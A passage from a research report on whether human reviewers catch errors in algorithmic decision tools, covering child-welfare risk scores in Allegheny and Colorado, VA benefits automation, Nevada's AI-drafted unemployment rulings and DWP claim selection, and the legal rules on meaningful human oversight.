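The 43% only roughly measures how often staff caught errors, because a wrong score does not always call for a different decision. A family with little history may still need a visit because of what the caller saw. Even the "correct" score, which the model would have calculated from the right data, could be wrong. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions of the model stopped predicting repeat reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

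Staff may have formed a view from the call and the records and given the score little weight, without realising that it was wrong. This would still protect families from the fault, but only if staff had time to read the records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did well. The staff had the correct records and time to inspect them, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also did not explain its scores. If it had displayed the data behind each score, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records, a danger similar to that of AI-written asylum summaries.

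### New, experienced and temporary staff

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) looked at whether staff who had never worked without the tool relied on it more than those who had. It analysed 28,736 reports handled by 76 Allegheny screeners between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven screeners were senior staff who had worked there before the tool, 16 were junior staff who started afterwards, and 49 were temporary staff, whom the county hired to help with the caseload.

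Junior staff followed the scores slightly more closely than senior staff did. For otherwise similar reports, each additional point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points among senior staff and 1.1 among junior staff. From the lowest score to the highest, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for junior staff. Senior staff opened more investigations at every score. They may have had harder cases, since supervisors said they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced people.

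However, experience made no clear difference to how staff responded to scores that were too low. The table covers 12,981 reports without a "mandatory" label and compares wrong scores with correct ones at the same displayed value.

| Staff | Change in investigations when the score was too low (percentage points) | Change when the score was too high (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | +13.8 | −2.0 |
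| Junior | +14.8 | +1.7 |
| Temporary | +14.0 | −1.5 |

This partly answers the earlier study's question of whether people who had always worked with the tool could correct its mistakes. They apparently could, at least in their first two years. The result matters because American child-welfare caseworkers have on average less than two years' experience in their posts, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, so an agency could soon have hardly anyone left who remembers working without a score.

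The changes in the last column, however, are small and could be due to chance, so staff were about as likely to investigate a family whose score was too high as one whose score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about leaving a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, and that scores that are too high may be harder to recognise. The size of the errors might also matter, because the analysis treats a score that is one point too high the same as one that is ten points too high.

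The study had no reliable record of which children had been maltreated, so it shows how closely different groups followed the scores but not who made the best decisions.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties and used hospital records to see what happened to the children. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers went through new reports. One person typically looked up records while another took notes, and the team had to agree unanimously on a decision. The team could look up the score once someone had read the caller's allegation aloud. The score was based mainly on earlier contact with child protection and did not include the new allegation.

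The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The software randomly selected which families' scores the teams could see, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams could ignore the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score, about a tenth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from 166 per 1,000 children to about 132.

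These estimates are uncertain. The result for the index is only just statistically significant, and none of the six measures is significant alone, although all six fell. The researchers registered the six measures in advance, but not their method of combining them. Other methods also pointed to less harm, though one gave weaker evidence. This is encouraging evidence that the tool protected children, but another trial could find a noticeably smaller effect.

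### How the teams used the score

When teams had the score, they seem to have chosen different children to investigate within each range of scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or high-scoring families more often. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries in 6% of the children they visited when teams had decided without the tool, and in about 11% when teams had used it. The children teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer signs of harm later, which suggests teams had become better at recognising who could safely go without a visit.

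A score can be useful even when staff don't follow it. Many high-scoring families had recently been investigated, so another investigation might not have helped. Notes from meetings where teams had the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody, and what was new or had happened before. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on whether the latest report showed a change.

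The tool may also have corrected a bias in the teams' decisions. Without it, the teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score. With it, the rates were comparable. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the agency had ignored the staff's judgement and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have fared no better than they did when staff used the tool. The algorithm alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign that this would have reduced harm more. This is good evidence that the staff contributed something, although the algorithm did not decide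 any cases alone in the trial.

The trial tests whether people with a tool can make better decisions than people alone, which is possible only if they sometimes use the score and sometimes consider information beyond it. It does not measure how many errors staff catch, because it did not introduce any wrong scores.

### Long discussions and hard cases

Almost all of the improvement came from complex cases, which Grimon and Mills identified in three ways. A negative number in the table means less harm when the tool was available.

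| Sign of a complex case | Share of children | Effect of the tool where the sign was absent | Effect where it was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's notes expressed uncertainty | 52% | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| The team discussed the report for at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| The child had a relevant hospital visit in the previous 180 days | 16% | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The researchers randomised access to the score, but the teams decided for themselves how long to talk, and they presumably talked longer about difficult cases. Among children whose scores the teams could not see, those they discussed for at least 15 minutes went on to show more signs of harm than the others. The second row therefore does not establish that the tool works best when staff have more time.

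The effect may be larger in long discussions because the tool helps with difficult cases, however long the team spends on them, or because it helps only when the team has time to think about what the score means. A ten-minute limit on every discussion would preserve most of the benefit under the first explanation but remove much of it under the second. To find out which is right, an agency would have to randomize both the length of discussions and access to the tool.

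The evidence for a difference between long and short discussions is also fairly weak by the usual statistical standard. Even so, setting a time limit based on the average report would be risky, because it would mainly cut short the discussions in which the tool appeared to help.

The tool improved the county's decisions but did not significantly change how long the teams talked. The county therefore had no time saving to turn into a higher output target, whereas the Home Office could do this with its asylum tools.

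### Teams that kept to their own decisions

Another Colorado study recorded what staff said when they saw a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, covering 207 reports. The meetings were part of a separate randomised trial, which began in February 2019 according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Some teams could use a tool that scored families from 1 to 20 and were supposed to reach a view before looking at the score.

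Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three minutes on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegations. Reviews took between one and 40 minutes. Reports that took less than five minutes were usually clear-cut, with no earlier contact and no allegation serious enough to justify a visit.

The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse because important information was missing. A score of 16 prompted a member to argue that the child's cuts still needed explaining. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 led the team to contact colleagues already dealing with the family. Across the reports with scores, the score had no clear relationship to the decision to investigate.

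Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score conflicted with the team's decision, members usually explained why the tool might be wrong. They said it put too much weight on old events or a parent's drinking, or that it lacked information about the child's current living arrangements. These are real limitations of a tool that relies on past records. But some staff also wrongly expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, when the tool did not use them.

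These teams clearly did not defer to the tool, but that does not prove they were right. Eiermann and colleagues did not establish which scores were misleading, so the staff could have dismissed some useful warnings. The teams also never questioned a score that agreed with their decision. If both the team and the tool underestimated the danger to a child, the score would only have made the team more confident.

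The teams knew researchers were recording them. The tool was also new, and staff could have come to trust it more as they got used to it. The larger trial found that access to the tool slightly increased investigations of high-risk families, so it probably influenced a few more decisions than the transcripts suggest.

### The work a tool creates

At a hotline, the software collects most of its data automatically. Elsewhere in child protection, caseworkers may have to gather information about families and enter it themselves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of observation at an agency where caseworkers did this. When the algorithms did not work as intended, they disrupted the agency's procedures and made its decisions less consistent. Caseworkers then had to fix the resulting problems, which the researchers call *repair work*.

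The agency did not reduce staff's other duties to make room for the repair work, so it took time from people who were already short of it. Even a tool bought to save time can therefore leave staff with less time to question its output. An agency that measures only how quickly the software produces a score will overlook the time staff lose to repairs.

This observational study can show how the extra work arises, but it does not measure how long that work took or how many errors staff missed as a result. Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool that led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, so it was not a cheap substitute for staff time.

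### Why these staff could disagree

The three hotline agencies had some important conditions in common.

| | Allegheny County | Grimon and Mills's trial | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A screener, with a supervisor | A team of about five | A team |
| When staff saw the score | After entering the report | After hearing the allegation | After forming a first view |
| Time per report | 25–35 minutes, including the call and paperwork | At least 15 minutes for about a quarter of children | 12 minutes on average |

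Staff in all three places had the caller's account as well as the family's records, which is probably their greatest advantage over an official who sees only a summary or a colour rating. They also learned about the allegation before they saw the score. In laboratory experiments, people copied fewer errors from advice when they gave their own answer before seeing it.

In Colorado, a worker who doubted a score could tell colleagues, and in the two Douglas County cases where a team changed its mind, one person's unease was enough to reopen the discussion. But screeners in Allegheny corrected wrong scores without a team meeting, so discussion may be helpful but not essential. It also takes a lot of staff time. A 15-minute discussion among five people uses 75 minutes, while a visa officer in Croydon had less than six minutes for a green application.

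All three agencies trained staff to use the tool. Allegheny and Douglas County gave them three hours of instruction, and staff in the other county practised on examples in which the score alone would have led to the wrong decision. No study compared trained staff with untrained ones, so the effect of training is unknown.

### Caseloads and busy days

Cheng and Chouldechova write that Allegheny County received nearly 15,000 reports a year. The 11 senior screeners handled 11,680 of the reports in the study over 37 months, or about 29 a month each if they all worked there throughout. At half an hour per report, each screener would have spent less than 15 hours a month on them. The true workload was higher, because these figures leave out any other duties and the reports that staff had no choice about. Even so, there is no sign in them that screeners had to rush as the visa officers did.

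Temporary staff handled a quarter of the reports in the study, so the county dealt with some of the pressure by bringing in more people. The temporary staff corrected understated scores about as well as permanent staff did. An agency that handled the same number of calls by giving screeners less time for each one might not get the same result.

Researchers could use the Allegheny data to test directly whether a higher caseload makes officials miss an algorithm's mistakes. Staff saw wrong scores on both busy and quiet days while the fault lasted, so researchers could compare how often staff corrected those scores when many calls came in and when few did. The comparison would need to allow for differences in the kinds of reports that arrive on busy days, but it would come closer than any existing study to answering the question.

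The test would have to count the two kinds of error separately. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45% because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. When investigators are overloaded, screeners may close more reports, including some with high scores. They would then override more high scores on busy days without reading the files more carefully, and some of the children whose cases they closed would have needed a visit.

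## Benefit claims and appeals: staff output credits and machine-prepared decisions

A child-protection screener finishes a report by either closing it or sending an investigator, but benefit staff can often also send a claim back for more evidence. A reviewer who doubts what a machine has prepared may need to do this, but the claim then stays unfinished and may earn the reviewer little or no credit. The best evidence on this comes from American veterans' benefits, where a watchdog has examined both the staff's work and the software. Nevada's unemployment appeals and Britain's Universal Credit have newer tools, and much less is known about how staff use them.

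### Credit for moving a claim forward

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation to veterans whose illness or injury comes from their military service. One employee gathers the evidence, another rates the disability from 0% to 100%, and others prepare and authorise the award. Staff earn production credit for their work, and those who earn too little may face discipline.

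If a claim isn't ready, for example because a medical examination is missing, staff can *defer* it, which returns it to an earlier stage. AFGE, the union that represents most of these staff, told the Senate in its *Statement for the Record* (2021) that a deferral may earn limited credit or none. Staff cannot know at the outset that a claim isn't ready, so they may spend hours on it before deferring it. The union argued that this encourages them to advance or deny claims too early. The union has an interest in easier standards, and VA had changed the standards six times in the six months before the statement, so today's rules may differ. But one worker made a similar point to NBC News, saying it was easier to look for something that would discredit a claim (Slayton, 2023, *VA claims processors overwhelmed, quitting from high case load*).

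In a fictional example, an official must earn five credits in a 480-minute day. Each decision takes 90 minutes and earns one credit. If the official spends an hour on a claim and then defers it, which earns no credit, the remaining 420 minutes are enough for only four decisions. Denying the claim on the existing evidence would take another 30 minutes, earn a credit and leave time for four more decisions.

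Full credit for every deferral, which the union wanted, would give staff a reason to send back difficult claims after a few minutes and leave them for somebody else. Unnecessary deferrals were already common. *Deferrals in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2019), a report by VA's Office of Inspector General, estimates that 20% of about 116,000 deferrals made between February and April 2018 were wholly or partly unnecessary. The unnecessary deferrals in its sample delayed claims by an average of 43 days. Credit based on the time a deferral normally takes would reduce the penalty for deferring without making it the quickest way to reach a target.

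VA classed 61% of the nearly 832,000 deferrals in the 2018 fiscal year as avoidable, meaning that staff at an earlier stage had wrongly marked the claim as ready for a decision. We would expect this if credits encouraged staff to pass claims on too soon, although poor training could have the same result.

Staff also had little room to explain a deferral. For most deferral reasons, the software limited comments on a claim that was ready for a decision to 250 characters, so some staff deliberately picked a less accurate reason that allowed 6,000. If a supervisor cancelled a deferral as unnecessary, the person who had made it usually did not hear about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended clearer guidance on when staff should defer a claim and when they should fix an error themselves. VA issued that guidance by January 2019.

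### The official who authorised 85,000 claims

Before VA pays a claim, a senior official normally checks the award and the letter to the veteran. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes one such official in Philadelphia, who authorised about 85,300 claims in three fiscal years. The official spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with about 21 minutes for colleagues nationwide, and sometimes authorised 150 in a day.

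The inspectors randomly sampled 32 decisions from the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27 of them. They estimated that about 84% of the official's 15,600 decisions in that period had errors, though with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be from 68% to 93%. Some errors changed what veterans received, while others affected only VA's records.

The inspectors did not check a similar sample of colleagues' work, so the speed alone may not account for all of the errors. But VA's computer records show that the official opened only 28 claim applications over the six months, although the official needs the application to see whether a decision covers everything a veteran asked for. For about 300 decisions, the official opened no documents. In two sampled cases, the rating staff had overlooked a claimed disability, which anyone who opened the application could easily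 have noticed.

The official was checking colleagues' work, so the case is evidence about signing without reading, not about deference to algorithms. It also shows why managers may tolerate the practice. Completed claims count towards the performance ratings of regional directors and their managers, and sometimes affect directors' bonuses. In the 2024 fiscal year the Philadelphia office completed 67,151 claims, above the 61,961 it needed for a "fully successful" rating. It would have fallen far short without this official's 22,530 claims, unless others had taken over the work. An assistant manager wrote that it would take four people to replace the official.

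Philadelphia's managers said the official received simple claims that a supervisor had screened. After a district director objected in October 2023 that nobody could do the job properly at that speed, the office set a limit of eight to ten authorisations an hour. The limit still allowed only six to eight minutes for each authorisation, and it did nothing to ensure that the official opened the right documents.

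Routine quality checks did not reveal the problem, and the Philadelphia official met the quality standard in all three years. Reviewers generally looked at three randomly chosen cases a month for each senior official. This official authorised about 2,370 claims a month, so reviewers saw roughly one in 800, whereas three cases would have been one in 42 for an average colleague.

If 84% of decisions had errors, three random cases would almost always include at least one, so the small number of checks cannot be the whole explanation. The routine reviewers must have missed errors that the inspectors found, or counted fewer things as errors.

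### Evidence summaries that left things out

In December 2021, VA began using software to gather evidence for claims about high blood pressure. The software extracts readings and medicines from VA treatment records and lists them on a summary sheet for the person who decides the rating. The sheet carries a warning that the software does not search every source, so staff must still review all the evidence.

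VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the first 183 claims. Some sheets left out blood pressure readings or medicines, gave wrong readings, or did not mention that a reading came from a stressful emergency room visit. The inspectors concluded that the sheets did not reduce the work of reading the file. As with the AI summaries in British asylum work, staff could save much time only if they read less than the rules required.

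Sixteen of the 60 decisions were inaccurate. The inspectors mainly blamed instructions that differed from VA's own manual on how to weigh blood pressure readings and when to order an examination. Even an official who read every page instead of trusting the sheets could have reached the wrong decision by following those instructions.

VA's internal review had rated the sheets 100% accurate, including some that the inspectors found deficient. A contractor later found faults in every sheet it examined. VA had checked the quality of only three of the 183 decisions. In December 2025, VA OIG recorded its recommendation to improve the sheets as implemented and closed it.

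### Overriding the rating software

The software that staff use to rate disabilities also gives warnings and calculates results, and staff must give a reason to override either. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that staff overrode the software about 50,800 times between April and September 2024. The inspectors accepted every override they sampled in three categories, including changes to the calculated disability rating and to the payment start date. These categories made up nearly half of the total.

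The other overrides concerned warnings that appear when the rules restrict calling a veteran back for another examination or when staff rate the same symptoms twice. In these two categories, 37% of overrides were unjustified or badly explained. Staff should not have made about 5,200 of them, and another 4,700 were right but inadequately explained. Across all five categories, then, only about one override in ten was wrong.

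That is a good record, and the overrides matter because VA's calculators make mistakes. One wrongly lowered payments for certain complex illnesses and injuries, according to *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars* in the Dayton Daily News. But the inspectors sampled only cases where staff disagreed with the software, so they could not estimate how often staff accepted a wrong result. The British managers who checked visa officers' disagreements had the same limitation.

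VA had no published guidance on what a good reason for an override should contain. It had also removed override reviews from its quality teams' duties by July 2020, so staff had to give reasons that nobody routinely checked. For some warnings, they only had to choose a reason from a list. This requirement takes little time but won't do much to make a hurried official reconsider.

### Grants that no official reviews

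VA no longer requires a reviewer to approve some payments to the survivors of veterans. Its software reads the death certificate and application and, if the claim meets its rules, can grant the benefit, authorise payment and produce the letter. Claims that the software cannot grant go to staff. A person therefore handles every claim that might be refused, but no one has to check the claims that the software grants, including any it grants by mistake.

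VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers an estimated 8,100 automated decisions from September 2023 to August 2024. At least 8,000 had a legal or procedural fault in the decision or letter, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 2% involved improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. In some of these cases, no medical evidence linked the death to military service.

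VA's quality checklist for automatic decisions mostly covers whether the software extracted the data correctly and followed its rules. The checklist for staff decisions also covers whether staff researched the claim properly and reached an appropriate decision. If a rule is wrong, an automatic grant can pass the first checklist and fail the second. VA accepted a recommendation to revise its checklists but did not agree that they should be identical.

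A 2022 law required VA to explain to Congress how its plans for new technology would incorporate several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". A VA official told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. That statement and the inspectors' account can both be true, because payments to survivors are a separate benefit.

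### Has automation increased the errors?

VA recorded more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence for claims in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in 2026. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, which presents an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University, links the rise to a tool called Automated Decision Support. VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors.

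The timing fits, but much else changed in those years. Veterans submitted 80% more claims in 2026 than in 2022, according to *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors* (Keller, 2026). A 2022 law made many more illnesses eligible, and VA hired thousands of new staff to process the claims. The rise in claims alone cannot account for a fivefold increase in errors. However, many of these errors are found when a veteran asks for a review, so more requests would uncover more of them. A fair test would compare similar claims processed with and without the tool.

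The average time to a decision fell from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 78.6 in May 2026, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA processes 2M disability benefits claims in record time* (2026), and VA later put its accuracy at 93.88%. Faster payment helps veterans who are owed money. Accuracy may be lower in some areas, though. The American Legion Department of California reports that in a 2026 review of cases about reducing or ending compensation, the inspectors found at least one error in about 34% of cases.

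Staff say that unreliable tools add to the pressure. Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski told the July hearing that examiners felt like unpaid software testers, and that VA punished them for missing production standards without giving them working tools. She is a political opponent of the administration, but a senior GAO official had also said, at an earlier hearing reported by The American Legion, that the volume of claims can affect how well they are reviewed. Neither statement shows that busier staff miss more of the software's errors.

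### Nevada's five-minute rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and has 30 days to issue a written ruling. In 2024 the state agreed to buy a generative AI system from Google to draft those rulings. The system compares the hearing transcript with earlier cases and the law, then recommends a decision. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) adds that the referee is supposed to verify the system's findings and the legal provisions it cites.

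Carl Stanfield, the employment department's IT administrator, told The Nevada Independent that a ruling took an average of three hours by hand and that the software could produce one in five minutes. That five minutes excludes the referee's review, which the department estimated by March 2026 would add 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. An average appeal would then take 15 to 35 minutes instead of three hours. The simplest appeals, which referees can decide in ten minutes, would take longer with the software.

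Under the plan described in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee either signs the AI's draft or revises it, and the department investigates any discrepancy. A committee was to check for invented facts and bias every week while the state adjusted the system, then every quarter. Investigating discrepancies could help the department find faults, but if referees have to take part, they will spend extra time on each draft they disagree with.

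Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, argued that the state would save the time it wanted only if the review was very cursory. This goes too far, because part of the three hours is spent writing. The referee has also heard the witnesses, so may recognise a false statement in the draft.

Her argument is stronger where a draft depends on details. At 150 spoken words a minute, an hour's hearing produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That is longer than the department's estimate for the whole review, so a referee who kept to that estimate would have to rely on memory for much of the hearing. Another lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own, so a fact the software invented could survive an appeal.

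The launch took much longer than the few months officials expected in 2024. In tests on old appeals, the software sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said the state had fixed both problems. The contract requires the software's decisions to be correct in 90% of cases, as judged by state workers, although the department wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, referees would have to find 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for rulings that referees write unaided.

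Speed had also become less urgent. Nevada's backlog fell from more than 40,000 appeals in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 before the state began using the tool. In March 2026 the department planned to start using it within weeks, at a total cost of $2.6 million. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, says the department has since introduced the tool and that claimants cannot opt out. The state has not yet shown how often referees change the drafts, or whether it expects them to decide more appeals with the tool.

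### When most selected claims are correct

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Targeted Case Reviews to find claims with wrong payments, and in 2026 it began testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims to review. Selection by the model signals to staff that a claim may be worth checking, but the output does not include a recommendation to stop or reduce a payment.

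IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported research by the Administrative Fairness Lab showing that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The article doesn't give the dates or number of reviews behind the figure. The figure covers reviews in general rather than the AI trial, so reviews selected by the model may find errors more or less often. If it is accurate, nearly four people with correct payments are reviewed for every one whose payment is wrong.

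The DWP replied that its staff would always make the decisions, that it would support vulnerable people during a review, and that the programme had already saved £1.7 billion. Its most senior civil servant, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected, but neither statement addressed the 21% figure.

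An official who knows that a model selected a claim could read it differently. Suppose that 210 of 1,000 selected claims contain an error, and that an unexplained payment into the claimant's bank account appears in 60% of the wrong claims and 30% of the correct ones. Officials will see such a payment in 126 wrong claims and 237 correct ones, so a claim with one has about a 35% chance of being wrong. An official who assumes that half of all selected claims are wrong would put the chance at 67%, and might reduce the benefit even though the claim is more likely to be correct.

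The official may also count the same clue twice. If the model selected the claim because of the bank payment, the selection adds no further reason for suspicion. An official who doesn't know why the model selected the claim cannot correct for this, and the DWP says some of the criteria must stay confidential. An official who finds nothing wrong in four claims out of five may instead start to skim and miss the problem in the fifth.

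A short review time would make either habit harder to resist. The fair response to an unexplained payment is to ask the claimant about it, but that keeps the review open. The DWP could mix in randomly chosen claims, without telling staff which are which, to find out whether the selection itself affects decisions.

### What counts as finished work

| | What counts as finished | What happens when a reviewer holds back |
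|---|---|---|
| Veterans' claims, individual staff | An action that moves the claim forward | A deferral may earn limited credit or none, according to AFGE in 2021 |
| Veterans' claims, regional office | A completed claim | An unfinished claim adds nothing to the office's total |
| Nevada appeals | A signed ruling, due within 30 days | The referee revises the draft and the department investigates |
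| Universal Credit reviews | No published rule for staff; the DWP publicises money saved | No published rule on asking for more evidence |

American patent examiners, like staff in the veterans' system, earn credit for finished work, and they can finish by either granting or rejecting an application. Such credit penalizes doubt more in the veterans' system, because the right answer there may be that a case cannot be decided yet.

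An official may have a summary sheet that seems to be missing some blood pressure readings. VA's rules require the official to read the full file, but on a busy day the target may not allow time for it. The credits also favour deciding from the sheet, which earns a credit, over deferring the claim, which may earn nothing. With so few quality checks, a mistake will probably stay hidden unless the veteran challenges the decision.

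In May 2024, managers at the board that hears veterans' appeals proposed to enforce attorneys' quotas every four months and to require that 92% of their cases get a quality grade of 3 or above, according to AFGE Local 17's *Performance Standards Changes*. The union objected that attorneys were already burned out. The Philadelphia official met a quality standard for three years, so such a standard can stop people from meeting a quota with careless work only if graders read the files.

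Money saved is a riskier measure for the DWP to emphasise. If an official wrongly reduces someone's benefit, the reduction looks like a saving until the claimant gets it reversed, and a claimant who doesn't know how to challenge it may never do so.

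## What the law asks of reviewers, and ways to secure them enough time

The main European, British and American rules on human review require reviewers to have authority, competence and a real influence on the result, but none sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Each agency decides how many cases a reviewer handles. European and Dutch regulators now warn that a rushed review may not be meaningful, but they give no figure either. An agency that wants its staff to catch errors therefore has to make sure they have enough time, and most of the methods for doing so have had little testing in public offices.

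### What the rules require

| Rule | Words that matter most for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, Article 22 | Restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" |
| EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 | Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" |
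| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Reviewers need "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the decision and protects the people concerned. The restriction does not apply if an official is meaningfully involved, so agencies have an incentive to claim that their officials really review each case. Under the guidelines on Article 22, those officials should be competent, have the authority to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not specify how much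 time officials should have for this.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the German company SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision under Article 22 when it produced a credit score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to offer a contract. The ruling made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that hurried officials nearly always follow, although the case was about private lending.

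A regulator can act on these rules even if they set no minimum review time. The Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) advised that public bodies may select people for checks automatically, without a specific law allowing it, if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and a meaningful human review follows. It later raised concerns about the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst). According to the tax administration's response, one concern was that such a review did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet prove that it did. An agency may therefore need evidence of what its reviewers do, such as records of which documents they opened and for how long.

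The AI Act's high-risk category includes tools that public bodies use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to examine asylum and visa applications. Article 14 requires developers to design these tools so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the tool to give those people "necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time, though the Act does not specify this. The organisation remains free to organise its own resources. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest. A tool that only does preparatory work, which might include summarising interviews, may fall outside the category unless it profiles people.

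The British Act replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It allows more decisions without human involvement, provided that people can make their case, contest the result and have a human review it. It also lets ministers define meaningful involvement in regulations, which could set a minimum review time or accept a fairly cursory review. Either choice would affect disputes such as Privacy International's complaint about the immigration enforcement tool.

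The American memorandum, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, applies to federal agencies whose AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It requires them to test the system before use and train the people who operate it. As part of this testing, an agency could check how reviewers cope with the planned caseload, but the memorandum does not require it.

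### The British rule against surrendering discretion

British courts have an older rule that when Parliament gives an official a choice, the official has to make it, whether or not they use software. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that a ministry may follow a policy as long as it will listen to someone with something new to say. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the High Court overturned a planning decision because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister make it.

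By the same logic, an official may use a risk score as a guide but may not treat it as decisive. The rule does not apply where the law leaves the official no choice, as in a benefit calculation that follows a fixed formula. Even then, the official may have to consider the relevant evidence, a duty that the legal opinion on the asylum tools also relied on.

Courts developed the rule to deal with policies and pressure from other officials, and it is difficult to use against rushed decisions. A judge asks whether the official kept an open mind in one case, not whether the office had enough staff. The applicant would also have to find out how the official reached the decision. Computer logs could help with this, and a record like the one from Philadelphia, of an official who opened no documents, would be strong evidence that nobody had really exercised the discretion.

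### Regulators on time pressure and targets

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, advises organisations to give reviewers enough time, though the paper does not interpret the law. The EDPS notes that the amount of time depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver has committed an offence. The EDPS also proposes that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

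The paper's main example about targets is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without a proper review. According to EDPS, internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

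Staff may also follow their employer's priorities even without a numerical target. In experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. Employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that extra review time will do little good if managers make clear which answer they prefer.

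*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation draft from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is more specific about workload. It says that a review is less meaningful when the reviewer has less time, but that there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. It tells organisations to ask how many assessments a reviewer makes each day and whether a minimum is required. It also warns that daily numbers and commercial targets may leave reviewers too little time, or lead them to take too little.

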